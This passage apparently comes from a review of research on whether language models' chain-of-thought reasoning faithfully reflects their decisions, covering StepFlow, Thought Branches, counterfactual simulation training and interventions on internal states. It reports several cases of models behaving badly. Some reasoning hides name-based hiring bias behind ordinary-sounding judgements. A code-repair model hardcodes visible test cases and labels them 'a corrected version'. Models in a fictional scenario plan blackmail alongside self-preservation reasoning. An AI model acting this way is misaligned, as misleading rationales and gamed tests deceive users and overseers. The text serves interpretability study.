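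StepFlow seems to work for roughly the predicted reason. In one problem, the original model correctly derived the term +36 sin θ but dropped it when combining terms. With StepFlow, the model kept the term and got the right answer. Among the corrected AIME errors that Xu and colleagues classified, 72% involved losing an intermediate result or a premise. When they replaced the detected step boundaries with random ones, less than a third of the gain on a set of science questions remained. They still call the causal link between the patterns and the improvement suggestive rather than proved.

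In one failure case, the model wrongly dropped an absolute value in its third step, and later steps built on the mistake. StepFlow improved information flow, which made the model more consistent with its written steps but could not correct them, so the model carried the wrong result forward more reliably.

### Text that is used but misleading

A model can also depend on its written reasoning when that reasoning gives a misleading account of the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the names on the résumés to suggest different ethnicities and genders. They grouped similar sentences from the model's reasoning and estimated how much of the names' effect on the decision went through them. The average share was 77.5%, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight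 résumés. The estimate comes from a regression rather than from directly intervening on each sentence.

Such reasoning virtually never mentions ethnicity or gender. It contains ordinary judgements, such as that a previous job was too senior for this position, and the candidate's name affects which judgements the model writes. If the name's entire effect went through sentences like these, the text would have all three of Jia and colleagues' properties: it would predict the decision, the prompt would add nothing, and changing the text would change the decision. But a candidate rejected as overqualified would not learn from the text that the same résumé under another name might have received a different judgement.

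The term "completeness" is misleading because the formula requires the text to carry the prompt's influence on the answer, but not to identify that influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can also act through the text without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues found that this effect is usually gradual. As they inserted more of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the hinted answer became steadily more common, so no single sentence accounted for the bias.

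The code-repair experiment has a more blatant example. In its reasoning, a model trained with FACT wrote that the program read the dimensions incorrectly, then presented a table of the visible test cases as "a corrected version". A programmer could spot the cheat in this reasoning despite the label.

Conversely, the text as a whole can matter even when the stated motive doesn't. Macar and colleagues studied models that resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Removing sentences about self-preservation hardly changed the decision, but sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A score for the whole text can't distinguish these cases.

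Measures of information flow are still better than reading alone at finding the steps a model depended on. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed as many steps as they could while keeping the answer correct. Choosing steps by their gradients left the smallest set in nine of ten comparisons. Choosing them by another language model's reading of the text left more steps than removing them in random order. But they also note that the sentence "The answer is", followed by the correct answer, would be enough for the model to answer correctly. A reader would learn nothing from that sentence about how the model reached its answer.

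### Checking what the text means

An accurate stated reason should help a reader predict how the model will respond when the circumstances change. If a model rejects a job candidate only for being overqualified, it should still reject the same candidate under a different name, but perhaps not with a less senior job history. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this kind of test. A second model tries to predict the first model's answer to a changed question, once given the first model's original reasoning and once given only its original answer. The reasoning helps if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and misleads if it does the reverse.

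They also trained models to write reasoning that makes these predictions easier. This raised the simulator's score by 35 points for changes that removed a cue, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Models may therefore learn to report certain familiar influences without becoming much better at explaining their decisions in general.

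Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the model followed the stated steps, since different procedures can give the same answers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend matching written steps to internal states and changing those states. If a model writes that the hypotenuse is 13 and adds it to 5 and 12, changing its internal record of 13 to 14 should change the answer from 30 to 31. This tests both whether the step affects the answer and how.

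Such tests are hard to do at scale because a reasoning step usually spans several words, while most interpretability methods work on single tokens. Barez and colleagues also distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps contribute to the answer, from a faithful one, which also includes every other important influence. Changing 13 to 14 could confirm that the written addition contributed to the answer, but it wouldn't reveal that a hint had led the model to choose that method.
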